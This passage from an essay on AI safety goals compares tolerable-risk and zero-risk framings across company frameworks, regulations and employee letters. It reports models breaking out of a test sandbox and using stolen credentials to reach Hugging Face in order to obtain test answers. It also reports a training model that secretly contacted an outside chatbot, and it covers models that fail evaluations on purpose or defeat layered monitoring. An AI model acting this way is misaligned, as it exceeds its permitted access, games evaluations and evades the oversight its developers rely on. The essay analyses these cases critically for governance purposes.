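That range shows how much the result depends on which game most resembles the real problem, and no experiment has settled which one does. If five companies all made the same wrong assumption, their agreement would give false reassurance. The calculation would still be worth requiring, because a company that published a risk of 5 percent would have to explain why it was going ahead, and one that published 1 in a million would have to show how it reached that figure.

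### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The operator breaks a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, and a regulator looks for gaps. An AI company might claim that a model will not cause a catastrophe during six months of use by the company's own staff. To support this, it could argue that the model lacks the necessary abilities, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it would not try.

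A model that recognises tests weakens some of these arguments more than others. It could fail on purpose when testers measure its abilities, and act friendly when they look for harmful aims. The argument from safeguards is weakened less, because testers can assume the model is dangerous and have people or other models attack the safeguards as hard as they can. But the safeguards must still work against a model that may be more capable than those attackers.

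Jackson and colleagues point out that safety cases are not meant to cover every possible risk or to estimate how likely harm is. A company could fill some of the gap by using a risk model's results as evidence. A safety case can also be flawed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with a thirty-year record was safe anyway.

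Ord and colleagues suggest partly correcting for that kind of bias by having one team assess the risk and a second team try to show that the danger is real. A safety case suits this approach because the second team can challenge each claim separately. This makes flaws easier to find, which lowers the floor but can't remove it.

### Who should have to prove what

When neither side can prove its case, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict AI, arguing that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of a controversial guess. Price puts it on people who want to dismiss the danger. He compares this to a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to prove its case because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor could use the same comparison with the companies as the defendants,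 so the underlying disagreement is about which mistake would be worse.

For most AI models, people can correct a mistaken release, so Narayanan and Kapoor's rule is reasonable. For a system that might take control permanently, wrongly holding it back is usually easier to undo than wrongly releasing it, although people who could have been cured will die in the meantime. Developers also have the model, its training records and the staff who built it, while outsiders can't prove that a system is dangerous if the company won't let them examine it. Both points favour putting the burden of proof on developers of the most powerful systems.

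They don't favour a goal of literally zero risk, because no test or argument could ever show that a risk was zero. No one can measure the risk of going without advanced AI either, so uncertainty alone doesn't show that a permanent ban would be safer.

How much a developer would have to prove matters as much as who has to prove it. Suppose a company had two unrelated safety arguments, each with a 1 in 20 chance of being flawed, and a 10 percent risk of extinction if both failed. That would be a good safety case by present standards, and it would put the risk at about 1 in 4,000. Aaronson could accept that risk. But it is 25,000 times Russell's looser limit if all of the risk falls in one year, and far above Price's limit of 1 in 10 million, which he bases on airline accidents and treats as the most anyone might accept. A government that required either limit would in practice be banning such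 systems until researchers understood them much better, and it would be clearer to call the policy a ban.

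## Which goal companies, governments and researchers pursue

No government requires Russell's limit or Price's. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, have mostly written their own safety goals. Governments have told them what those goals should cover, but not how low the risk should be. Most of these documents use a word such as "acceptable" or "sufficient" where HSE or the NRC would give a number. This makes it harder to tell whether a document aims for tolerable risk or zero risk, and easy to assume its writers promised more than they did.

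### Three questions to ask

Anyone can classify a policy, a law or a research programme by asking:

1. Does it name or imply a level of risk at which work may proceed?
2. What must people do if the risk is above that level?
3. If the risk is below that level, must they still reduce it?

Safety rules in other fields include examples of both goals. HSE sets a level of risk, normally rules out anything above it, and requires operators to keep reducing risks below it, so its goal is tolerable risk. The Delaney Clause and Vision Zero have a zero-risk framing because neither sets a permitted level of risk, though only the Delaney Clause prohibits anything.

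Some documents contain no safety goal. A promise to hire an auditor, for example, doesn't specify how safe a product must be, though it may still be useful.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) normally stops asking for further reductions only when a risk is "broadly acceptable", which for one person means about a 1 in a million chance of death per year. A company that stops reducing a risk as soon as it judges it "acceptable" is treating the risk as if it were that small, even if it is larger.

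### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI has changed the wording of its goal several times. Its first Preparedness Framework, a trial version from December 2023, graded models from low to critical risk and allowed a release only if the model's risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place. In an update for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that before any release it checked whether its safeguards "reduce risk to acceptable levels".

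Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the medium-risk limit. The company promised not to deploy its most capable models until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI would therefore consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken suitable precautions. OpenAI would also stop testing models before release for their ability to manipulate people, and rely on its terms of service instead.

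All of these phrases imply a level of risk above zero. "Minimize" alone might have meant something like ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), but "sufficiently" lets OpenAI choose where to stop. A group of OpenAI's leaders assesses the residual risk and advises whether a model is "safe enough to deploy", in the words of OpenAI's announcement of the new version, but senior management can reject the advice.

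OpenAI defines severe harm by its size but doesn't state an acceptable probability for it. The term covers anything that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Extinction has no separate category, so the same standard applies to an accident that kills 5,000 people and one that kills everyone. The second would kill 1.6 million times as many people. Even under a rule that weighs every death equally, it would have to be 1.6 million times less likely to be as acceptable as the first.

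OpenAI's framework sets capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must then add safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards.

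A risk gets onto this list only if OpenAI can measure it, among other conditions. The company put a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown on a separate list of research topics, which have no such thresholds. This is awkward for anyone worried about extinction, because loss of control is the danger that people find hardest to measure. (The self-improvement thresholds cover part of it, since very fast progress could outrun human oversight.)

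### What happened when a model reached Critical

In 2025 OpenAI had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it built one. By August 2026 it thought a coming model, Astra, might reach that level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework and had added monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 percent. OpenAI had also paused some training of its newest model for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

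On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and prepared to release the model.

That was consistent with the wording, because the halt was meant to last only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. But in 2025 the company had not written the standard those safeguards would have to meet, so outsiders could not have predicted how long a halt would last or what would end it. For Astra, the Critical threshold worked as a signal to add precautions and continue, although it sounds like the top of a tolerable region.

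### OpenAI's documents from autumn 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research in isolation, use by OpenAI's own staff, and public release. Before each move, the company reviews the model and its safeguards. It may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard, 日本時事新聞 reports. This is a firmer answer than "sufficiently minimize" to what happens above the permitted level, though OpenAI still decides what counts as enough evidence.

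OpenAI relies on four layers of protection: training the model to behave as its developers intend, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. It expects that any layer may fail and designs the others to limit the damage. In September 2026, for example, a model in training used a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two more barriers. Resuming the work after a layer had failed only makes sense under a tolerable-risk goal.

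OpenAI does give one number: it can now cut off the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and it is trying to reduce that delay to zero. It also investigates every failed safeguard, whether or not the failure did any harm. This is the closest the company comes to a duty to keep reducing risk. But the 35-second figure measures how quickly a safeguard works, much as the NRC's benchmark for core damage measures the safety of a reactor. The NRC could connect its benchmark to the risk of death for people living nearby, whereas nobody has worked out how fast an AI company must be able to stop a model to keep the risk of catastrophe below a given level.

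In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI says it would like rules that require developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. Developers would have to make the case for safety, but the proposal doesn't specify how strong that case must be.

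In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for "evolving" limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each new capability threshold. In a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Downes is close to right if each company judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if somebody outside the company judges them, because a failed demonstration would then stop the work.

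The plainest statement of the tolerable-risk framing is in a filing, apparently OpenAI's, for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. It sorts risks into acceptable ones ("within tolerance"), ones that need mitigation, and unacceptable ones ("above tolerance"). These categories are nearly the same as HSE's three regions, but the filing gives no figures for them.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

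In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved. The second version, from October 2024, described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". Work could therefore proceed only while risks stayed below a level that the policy did not state. Anthropic did not commit to reducing a risk further once it judged that risk acceptable.

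The third version, from February 2026, weakened the promise to stop. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the stricter safeguards are in the second group. It argued that the world might end up less safe if one careful company paused while less careful ones carried on. It would still delay its work in some circumstances, mainly if it thought that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In return, it promised to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a list of safety goals to be judged against.

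The third version of Anthropic's policy still sets a tolerable-risk goal, but the level of risk at which work may proceed now depends partly on what competitors do. If Anthropic thought a model carried a serious risk and a rival was about to build something worse, the second version would have required it to stop, while the third might not. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much good a pause by one company would do. The public reports make it easier for outsiders to see how much risk the company is accepting.

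The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, dealt mainly with misuse. Later versions also cover models that might deceive their overseers or manipulate people. The company defines "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm" without safeguards. When it announced the third version in September 2025, it promised to analyse in detail, before a release, how it had reduced risks to "manageable levels".

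*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that Google DeepMind never defines "heightened" or "severe". Misalignment, in which a model has aims its developers did not intend, is the risk most relevant to extinction. The company calls its capability levels for this risk exploratory and attaches no "explicit risk acceptance criteria" to them. Google DeepMind therefore has a tolerable-risk goal in words for misuse, but it has only thresholds for loss of control and no goal yet.

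### How twelve companies scored

This criticism comes from an evaluation published in December 2025 by researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion could run from 0 percent, for something a company never mentions, to 100 percent. The companies included Amazon and Microsoft, as well as Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic, a small developer of coding models.

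Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could make up much of their shortfall without solving open scientific problems.

Scores for setting a risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, were among the lowest. Meta got 22 percent, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13, and almost all the others got less than 10. The researchers separately assessed whether a company describes its tolerance in words, whether it combines a probability with a severity, and how it chose the level.

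| What the researchers looked for | Best score | How companies did |
|---|---|---|
| A tolerance in words | 75 percent (Meta) | Eight of the twelve scored at least 25 percent |
| A probability combined with a severity | 10 percent (Meta, OpenAI and Magic) | No company gave one |
| Outside guidance on the level | 10 percent (Google DeepMind) | Almost all scored zero |

Meta earned its 75 percent score by listing the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. It got partial credit for probability only because it hoped its approach would encourage research on measuring risks and benefits. xAI defined the misuse it wants to prevent as causing more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it did not say how much risk of loss of control it would tolerate.

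The companies were no more exact about safeguards. None set a measurable target, such as letting fewer than 1 percent of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) succeed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI shared the best score, 50 percent, for promises to halt work if safeguards prove inadequate. xAI said it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

The scores are low partly because the field is young and the researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard. They scored only what the frameworks contain, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. SaferAI had helped write one of the twelve frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42, which came third. Anthropic's scores apply to a late revision of the second version of its framework, before the changes of February 2026.

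The criteria have a bigger limitation as a measure of how safe these companies are, because a company gets credit for having a risk tolerance, however high it is. A company that announced it would accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction could have scored higher than all twelve on combining a probability with a severity.

Companies have some reason to avoid numerical risk limits. They can't yet measure whether a model meets a limit of 1 in a million, and a published limit could be used against them in court. But the researchers give two good reasons to publish one anyway. A company that publishes no figure still chooses how much risk to accept when it chooses its safeguards, and nobody else can examine that choice. A published figure also makes it obvious when a company relaxes its standard. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August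 2025 left out. Grok 4, released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyber abilities.

### How marginal risk adds up

Several of these frameworks let a company judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a baseline such as the models already available. In the revision that SaferAI scored, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its own requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model with weaker protection, because the extra risk "attributable to us would be small". Meta promised to stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

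If criminals can already get instructions for an attack from a free model, there is a sensible argument against strict safeguards on a second model that would give the same instructions. The safeguards would annoy honest users and do little to prevent attacks, because criminals would gain almost nothing from the second model.

A limit on added risk becomes a problem when the baseline rises with each new model. Suppose the yearly chance of a large biological attack is 1 in 10,000, and each new model is allowed to add up to a tenth of the current risk. Each company compares its model with those already on the market, finds that it adds little risk, and releases it.

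| Models released | Yearly chance of an attack | Multiple of the starting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 in 3,900 | 2.6 |
| 25 | 1 in 920 | 11 |
| 50 | 1 in 85 | 117 |

The risk rose more than a hundredfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 85, without any company breaking the rule. A regulator who would have rejected a jump of that size never had the chance.

Fixing the baseline prevents this. If all fifty models together could add no more than a tenth to the original risk, the yearly chance would never rise above about 1 in 9,100. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for its biology capability thresholds, comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were common. A model that is no better than its competitors in 2026 can therefore still count as High.

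However, OpenAI lets the baseline move when it chooses safeguards. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm what the other developer has done, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's wording was, but they still allow safeguards to weaken, with the least careful company in effect setting the standard for the others. For example, if OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 percent of attackers and a rival's stopped 80 percent, OpenAI could drop to 81 percent and still be more protective than the rival.

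The argument for marginal risk is also much weaker for loss of control than for misuse. An attacker who already has one tool doesn't need another, so the second adds little risk. But a model that tries to take control is dangerous regardless of how many others exist. If five companies each run a system with an independent 1 percent chance of taking over, the total risk is 4.9 percent. The fifth company adds almost a full percentage point, so the risk from the other four doesn't excuse its own. A company that uses marginal risk for biological weapons should therefore use a limit on total risk for loss of control, but none of the three companies' frameworks has one.

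### What governments have asked for

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

The word "intolerable" comes from regulators like HSE, and it implies that risks below the threshold are tolerable. But each company chooses its own threshold, and the commitments don't require it to reduce a risk any further once the risk is below that threshold. The frameworks that SaferAI scored came out of these commitments, though six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one by the time of the evaluation.

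Companies may sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must write down their criteria for accepting a risk, including measurable tiers based largely on a model's capabilities, and leave a safety margin. They may go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable by those criteria. If not, they must take steps such as adding safeguards or keeping the model off the market. They must also keep assessing risks for as long as the model is in use.

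This answers all three questions better than Seoul did, but the EU has not chosen the acceptable level of risk either. A company can satisfy the code with a lax criterion if regulators don't object. It can also keep more than one set of definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the EU's rules and leaves the Preparedness Framework in place as the company's own approach to the most serious risks. It notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

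California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. The law enforces whatever goal a company has set for itself. The threat of fines also gives companies a reason to set vague goals, which are hard to violate.

Two agreements from the autumn of 2026 go less far. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls are due in January 2027. None of these measures specifies a level of risk. The standards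 could set one for auditors to check against, but auditors could instead check only that a company follows its own procedures.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but sets no common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Judged by the three questions, neither agreement has produced a safety goal so far. Both could still make people safer, because audits and incident reports provide evidence any later goal would need.

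### What technical research is for

Most technical safety papers don't set a safety goal. For example, researchers might improve a monitoring system so that it catches 99 percent of a model's attempts at sabotage instead of 95 percent. They show that the new system is better but usually leave others to decide whether a 1 percent miss rate is low enough. A company could use the result to justify a release, and a regulator could use it to decide whether to lift a ban.

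Monitoring and containment suit a tolerable-risk goal better than a zero-risk one, because they assume that a model may misbehave and try to limit the damage, which leaves some risk. For example, if each of OpenAI's four layers missed one attempt in ten and the layers failed independently, 1 attempt in 10,000 would get past all of them. If a clever enough model could defeat all four in the same way, so that they all missed the same attempts, 1 in 10 would. Better or additional layers can lower that fraction but can't bring it to zero.

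Proofs such as those proposed in *Guaranteed Safe AI* could in principle show that a system meets a much stricter risk limit, but someone still has to choose that limit.

Risk management assumes that the goal is tolerable risk. Ziosi and colleagues describe it as the work of eliminating risks or reducing them to an acceptable level, and their final stage, mitigation, continues until a risk is acceptable. For safety, they draw on an international guide, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Researchers who apply these methods to AI therefore adopt the same goal, often without arguing for it. That is reasonable for most hazards, but for extinction it leaves out the dispute over whether any level of risk is tolerable.

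### Campaigns for a halt

People who campaign for a halt have the clearest rule for systems above the permitted level of risk, which is that nobody may build them. They are less clear about what that level is. The Statement on Superintelligence and MIRI both call for a ban that lasts at least until scientists agree that development is safe. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants a pause on training the most powerful models until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. All three positions imply that work could proceed at some level of risk, probably a very low one.

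Stop AI, a protest group in San Francisco, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. It is one of the few groups with a strictly zero-risk goal, because no amount of evidence would change its position. A conditional ban and a company framework can set the same limit on acceptable risk and differ only in what happens before anyone has shown that a system meets it. Campaigners for a conditional ban want developers to wait until that has been shown, while companies mostly continue unless a test or an incident gives them a reason to stop.

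### How often anyone gives a number

The table applies the questions to each goal.

| Goal | Level at which work may proceed | What happens above it | Must people reduce the risk further? | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second version | "Acceptable levels" | Pause training or hold back the model | No | Tolerable risk |
| Anthropic, third version | Unstated, and partly dependent on competitors | Report the risk; delay in limited circumstances | It sets public goals for itself | Tolerable risk |
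| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "Sufficiently minimize" | Add safeguards; at Critical, halt until they are specified | Only a general aim to improve | Tolerable risk |
| OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk* | Evidence that meets its own standard | Stop training or withhold release | Partly, through constant testing | Tolerable risk |
| Google DeepMind | "Manageable levels" for misuse, none for misalignment | Add safeguards and review them before release | No firm duty | Tolerable risk for misuse |
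| Seoul commitments | Below "intolerable" | Do not develop or deploy | No | Tolerable risk |
| EU code of practice | Acceptable by the company's written criteria | Add safeguards or keep the model off the market | Continued assessment | Tolerable risk |
| White House accord and Paris Call | None | Nothing specific | No | No goal yet |
| Most technical research | None | Left to others | Usually the purpose of the work | Fits either |
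| The Statement, MIRI and PauseAI | What scientists or developers can show is safe | Nobody builds it | Not addressed | Zero risk, if "safe" means negligible risk |
| Stop AI | None | Permanent ban | Does not arise | Zero risk |

Companies and governments that have a safety goal for AI mainly pursue tolerable risk. Their version is looser than HSE's because few of them require anyone to keep reducing a risk that is already below the limit. No row of the table contains a probability of catastrophe, and neither does any of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored. Their figures are for deaths, dollars and seconds. The people who have proposed a probability, such as Russell, Aaronson, Kent and Price, did so in a personal capacity.

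## How AI company employees have organised, and why they might do so first

More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies have signed a public letter about the danger of what they are building. Neither the letter nor their employers' frameworks include a probability of catastrophe. Employees have mostly campaigned for the freedom to warn people and for a way to slow AI development if necessary.

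### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter known as the "right to warn" letter. Eleven of them were from OpenAI, according to the New York Post (2024). The signatories argued that because governments had no effective oversight of the companies, staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements kept staff quiet, and The Hill reported that six of the thirteen signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to support anonymous reporting of dangers, and not to punish anyone who spoke out. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record.

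OpenAI's exit agreements had caused a scandal a few weeks earlier. Under them, people who left could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. One of the thirteen, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign his, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the terms.

In early 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter about military AI, after Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the US Department of War. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they accused officials of pitting the companies against one another, a tactic they said could succeed only if "none of us know where the others stand".

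### The break-in and the July letter

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. They reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw they had found, then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. The evaluator METR later found that their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

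On 28 July, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter says the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and warns of a "real risk" that AI will improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time", the letter says, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow all of them together. The signatories' one request is that the US government support an international effort to create technical and governance tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

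The signatories do not ask any company to slow down now. They name neither zero risk nor a tolerable level of risk, and they do not mention extinction. The letter is not a safety goal, because it does not specify how safe AI must be or how much danger would justify using the tools. People who would accept a 5 percent chance of extinction and people who would accept none could both sign it.

The signatories disagree about what should happen next. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected some of their comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Vie McCoy of OpenAI is "not in favor of stopping" and promises to fight any permanent pause. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban.

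The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 a day later. By early August it had 1,324, according to Willison. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

Nate Soares of MIRI was glad the letter existed but accused it of "softpedaling". The letter opens by saying that AI could bring a much better future, though this is "not guaranteed". Soares took this to mean that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90 percent. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, it would be closed immediately. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's models breaking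 out of tests or future machines replacing humanity. He thought the security measures and oversight the letter recommends would do nothing to restrain a superintelligence that was improving itself. He would have written that society may need the option to stop.

Mowshowitz prefers Soares's wording but thinks far fewer people would have signed the letter if it had used the word "stop". He is probably right, which also makes the number of signatures weak evidence of how much risk employees would accept.

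### How many employees signed

On the evening of 28 July, Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz quotes his figures.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8 percent |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3 percent |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9 percent |
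| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2 percent |

The denominators are rough because they come from LinkedIn profiles, which may be out of date. The Google figure is the least reliable. Google's parent company employs about 190,000 people, so the 10,219 counted are only part of the company, but the signatories include staff from Google Cloud and other divisions. The 199 signatories would be about 0.1 percent of the whole company.

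Trask's numerators, the counts of signatures from each company, look sound. Trask searched the letter's web page, which might have counted some people twice. But the counts are close to those in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved the same day by akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub. That copy has 533 signatures from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. It also shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, did not give their names publicly.

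About 96 percent of staff at the three companies had not signed. Some of them presumably disagreed with the letter. Others may not have seen it on the first day, thought it was too weak, feared for their jobs, or worked in sales or accounting and felt unqualified to judge. Even if all 1,324 later signatures had come from these three companies, only 5 percent of their staff would have signed, so the signatures don't show that most employees support the letter.

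### Resignations and estimates

In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post on X that drew more than 115 million views. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first". He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026), but he worried that companies under pressure to race would have to cut corners later.

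Two Anthropic team leaders publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of a more than 10 percent risk within a decade in his reply. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to make a superintelligence's aims match people's. (The full wording is in Newport's critical essay, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*.) According to Gaydio, Hubinger considers the risk from present models low but fears a superintelligence that AI builds by improving itself. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

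In October, Geoffrey Irving put the chance that everyone dies at about 50 percent. He had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) explains that the figure is rough and reflects basic disagreements about AI. He doesn't expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course, so he wants to pause development now.

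Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that people inside an AI company may say "10 percent" to mean they are extremely uncertain, while an airline passenger who heard the same figure would expect someone to ground the plane. Some insiders avoid numbers. Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that the risk is "not zero" and that anything more exact would be a guess.

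These are estimates of the danger, not limits on how much of it to accept. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, but that doesn't mean he would accept a 10 percent risk. If he expects others to build superintelligence anyway and thinks his research lowers the risk from, say, 12 percent to 11, he could reasonably stay even if his own limit were close to zero.

The conflict inside the companies continued through the autumn. Milmo (2026), in *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning*, reported that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit because the company's "culture is broken". OpenAI also fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. In late November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that many employees no longer believed the companies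 could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want to stop training new models entirely. The sources are anonymous, and the article doesn't estimate how many employees hold either view.

### Whether insiders know more

Employees can use new models months before the public does, so the simplest explanation for their concern is that they know more. If this is right, the people with the most access should be the most worried, and outsiders should become more worried when they learn the same facts.

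Marks's remark about seniority fits this explanation, as does the number of chief scientists who signed in July. But Mowshowitz thinks the organisers focused on senior people, which would fill the list with well-known names even if junior staff were just as worried. People can also reach similar conclusions without inside information. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical AI researcher also put the chance of loss of control at 10 percent, though without Hubinger's ten-year deadline. Few of those researchers can have seen a frontier company's unreleased models.

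Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about ideas from safety research. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The experts who knew least about such ideas were also the least worried. Knowing these publicly available arguments may increase concern, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers.

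In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie gave a subtler account of how knowledge affects confidence. The engineers who produced the evidence about a missile's accuracy knew how uncertain it was. People committed to the missile who relied on the engineers' results were much more confident. Opponents of the missile and supporters of rival weapons were also doubtful. MacKenzie called the dip in uncertainty among the committed users the "certainty trough".

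If AI follows this pattern, researchers and outside critics should doubt a model's safety more than managers and salespeople do. Some employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web. Amodei fits the pattern less neatly because he runs a company and signed, but he used to be a researcher. A better test would compare the share of researchers who signed with the share of salespeople who did, but this can't be done with Trask's figures.

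People close to other hazards often worry less about them than the public does. In 1987, the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Polls for the American nuclear industry regularly find that people who live near reactors view nuclear power more favourably than the general public. These residents may depend on the plant for jobs, or have moved there because it didn't bother them. AI company employees have similar reasons to feel calm, so their alarm is somewhat stronger evidence of danger than alarm from people without those reasons.

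### Who chooses to work there

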